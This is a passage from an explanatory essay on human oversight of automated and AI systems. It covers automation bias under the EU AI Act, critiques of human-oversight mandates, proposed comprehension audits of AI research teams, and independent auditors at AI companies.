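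Making a named person responsible for an automated system is unfair, and probably useless, if that person cannot stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of oversight that gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it. A bank that makes an executive responsible for its monitoring software should therefore give that executive authority over the software's budget and thresholds. TD Bank's two compliance executives could not easily have expanded its monitoring under a flat budget.

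### Legal duties of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or asylum. Under Article 14, the company that supplies the system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the organization that uses it (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

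Article 14 also names automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that this is the only psychological bias the law names, and that the law's legislative history does not explain why.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the duty to address automation bias falls only on the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases a person has to review, how much time they get and whether anybody asks about the results. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, which they consider a plausible reading of Article 26 even though the article does not mention automation bias.

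They also fear that providers will treat displaying a notice as enough to ensure awareness. The experiments suggest that the notice's wording would matter. In the studies by Kupfer and Skitka, information about likely errors helped more than reminders of a duty to check. A notice listing the system's typical mistakes might therefore help, but a reminder to stay alert probably would not.

The duty would be hard to enforce. One wrong approval does not prove automation bias, because a careful person could also have made the mistake. Courts would need a pattern of decisions and would have to know which were wrong. Suppose a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which would fail a common test that requires 80%. Yet the employer might judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed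 percentage. Unless the right answer is known, a court cannot tell whether the overseer was wrong to accept the system's selection.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and the time spent on each decision. Timestamps would be damning in a case like Centeno's, but they would not identify people who look at the evidence without taking it in.

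Providers can exempt a system on the high-risk list from the duty by deciding, without prior review by an authority, that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports an assessment that a person has already completed. But a person can defer to a supporting system too. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before they claim the exemption. They also want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research, so that companies would have to follow it as it develops. Ideally, they would have every oversight arrangement tested experimentally, but they doubt that lawmakers would accept the cost.

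None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an EU amendment to the Act that year had postponed them until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay leaves time for the kind of tests Laux and Ruschemeier want, but it also means the Act has so far produced no evidence on whether such duties work.

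Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that such policies require. The policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person who has the final say, and vendors and agencies can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the plan goes to public review.

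One reply is that the law already requires more than a person's presence. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 calls for *effective* oversight, so a provider whose overseers approve everything would not comply. EU data protection law offers some support for looking past formal roles. In a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that a score could count as an automated decision if a lender relied on it decisively, even though someone at the lender could have decided otherwise.

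Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis, including that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, but they think organizations can design it better. They want one group of people to correct individual outputs, another to watch for patterns over weeks or months, and a third to enforce the rules. They would judge the whole arrangement by whether it reduces harm. Their proposal is a framework, and they present no trial showing that it works.

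The Michigan fraud cases partly support each side. The agency later reversed many of the penalties that investigators had handled, so Green is right that a human check can lend authority to bad decisions. But it reversed a far larger share of the penalties that the computer had decided alone, so removing the human check might have been worse, though the two groups of cases may have differed. Green's demand for evidence beforehand seems the most useful part of his argument, because it would have exposed the fault in both groups. That demand is also compatible with a legal duty of oversight if the duty includes a test.

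### Asking people to explain the work

Green's argument depends on someone being able to recognize a wrong output. But when AI writes most of a company's code, the people who approve it may not understand it. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits*, in which outside experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

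The auditors would choose an experiment, a dataset or a change to a training method, study it, and then invite the team to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. The team could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one team member would have to understand each important aspect of the work, including the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions. Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often no expert can.

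A team could pass, pass on condition that it filled certain gaps, or fail. If it failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problems. After repeated failures, a whole department could lose its permission to release anything.

Bodkin and colleagues do not want individuals to suffer for failing, because fear would encourage people to cram or bluff. Instead, the delay to the release would put pressure on the team and its managers. This might preserve much of the benefit of accountability, since few researchers want their colleagues to see them hold up a release. But a company in a hurry would have a strong reason to pressure the auditors, and managers could still find quiet ways to punish a researcher who caused a delay.

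The proposal meets several of Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability. Researchers would know before they approved the work that somebody might question them, and they could not easily guess the questions. However, by the time of the meeting they would be committed to the work, so they might defend a mistake they would otherwise have admitted. Auditors could reduce this problem by treating an admitted error as a sign of understanding.

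The sampling arithmetic is the same as for spot checks. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if one in twenty would fail, reaching that chance takes 90 audits. Auditors could not do that many quickly, so Bodkin and colleagues suggest they also look for warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the amount of code with little human comment.

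No AI company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one in ten projects would fail. Two auditors would work full-time, for about 1,000 hours in total, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time to give the auditors access. The pilot would test whether two auditors agree on the grades at least 90% of the time.

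Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the pilot found no gaps, they could not tell whether the staff understood everything or the audit was too easy. To help tell the difference, the organizers could borrow the idea of seeded errors and include a few people who had never worked on the project but had a day to study it. If those people passed as easily as the real team, the audit would not be measuring what it was supposed to.

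### Outside auditors at AI companies

Comprehension audits would need outsiders with close access to a company's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

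The effect of these promises of access will depend on what the auditors may examine and publish. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators includes testing whether staff understand the work. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far, the public version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

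The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that it also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. An AI company that picks its own auditor, pays them and decides whether to renew their contract is in much the same position as the factories that hired their own. A government could instead assign the auditors itself and test them by planting a few flaws that they should find.
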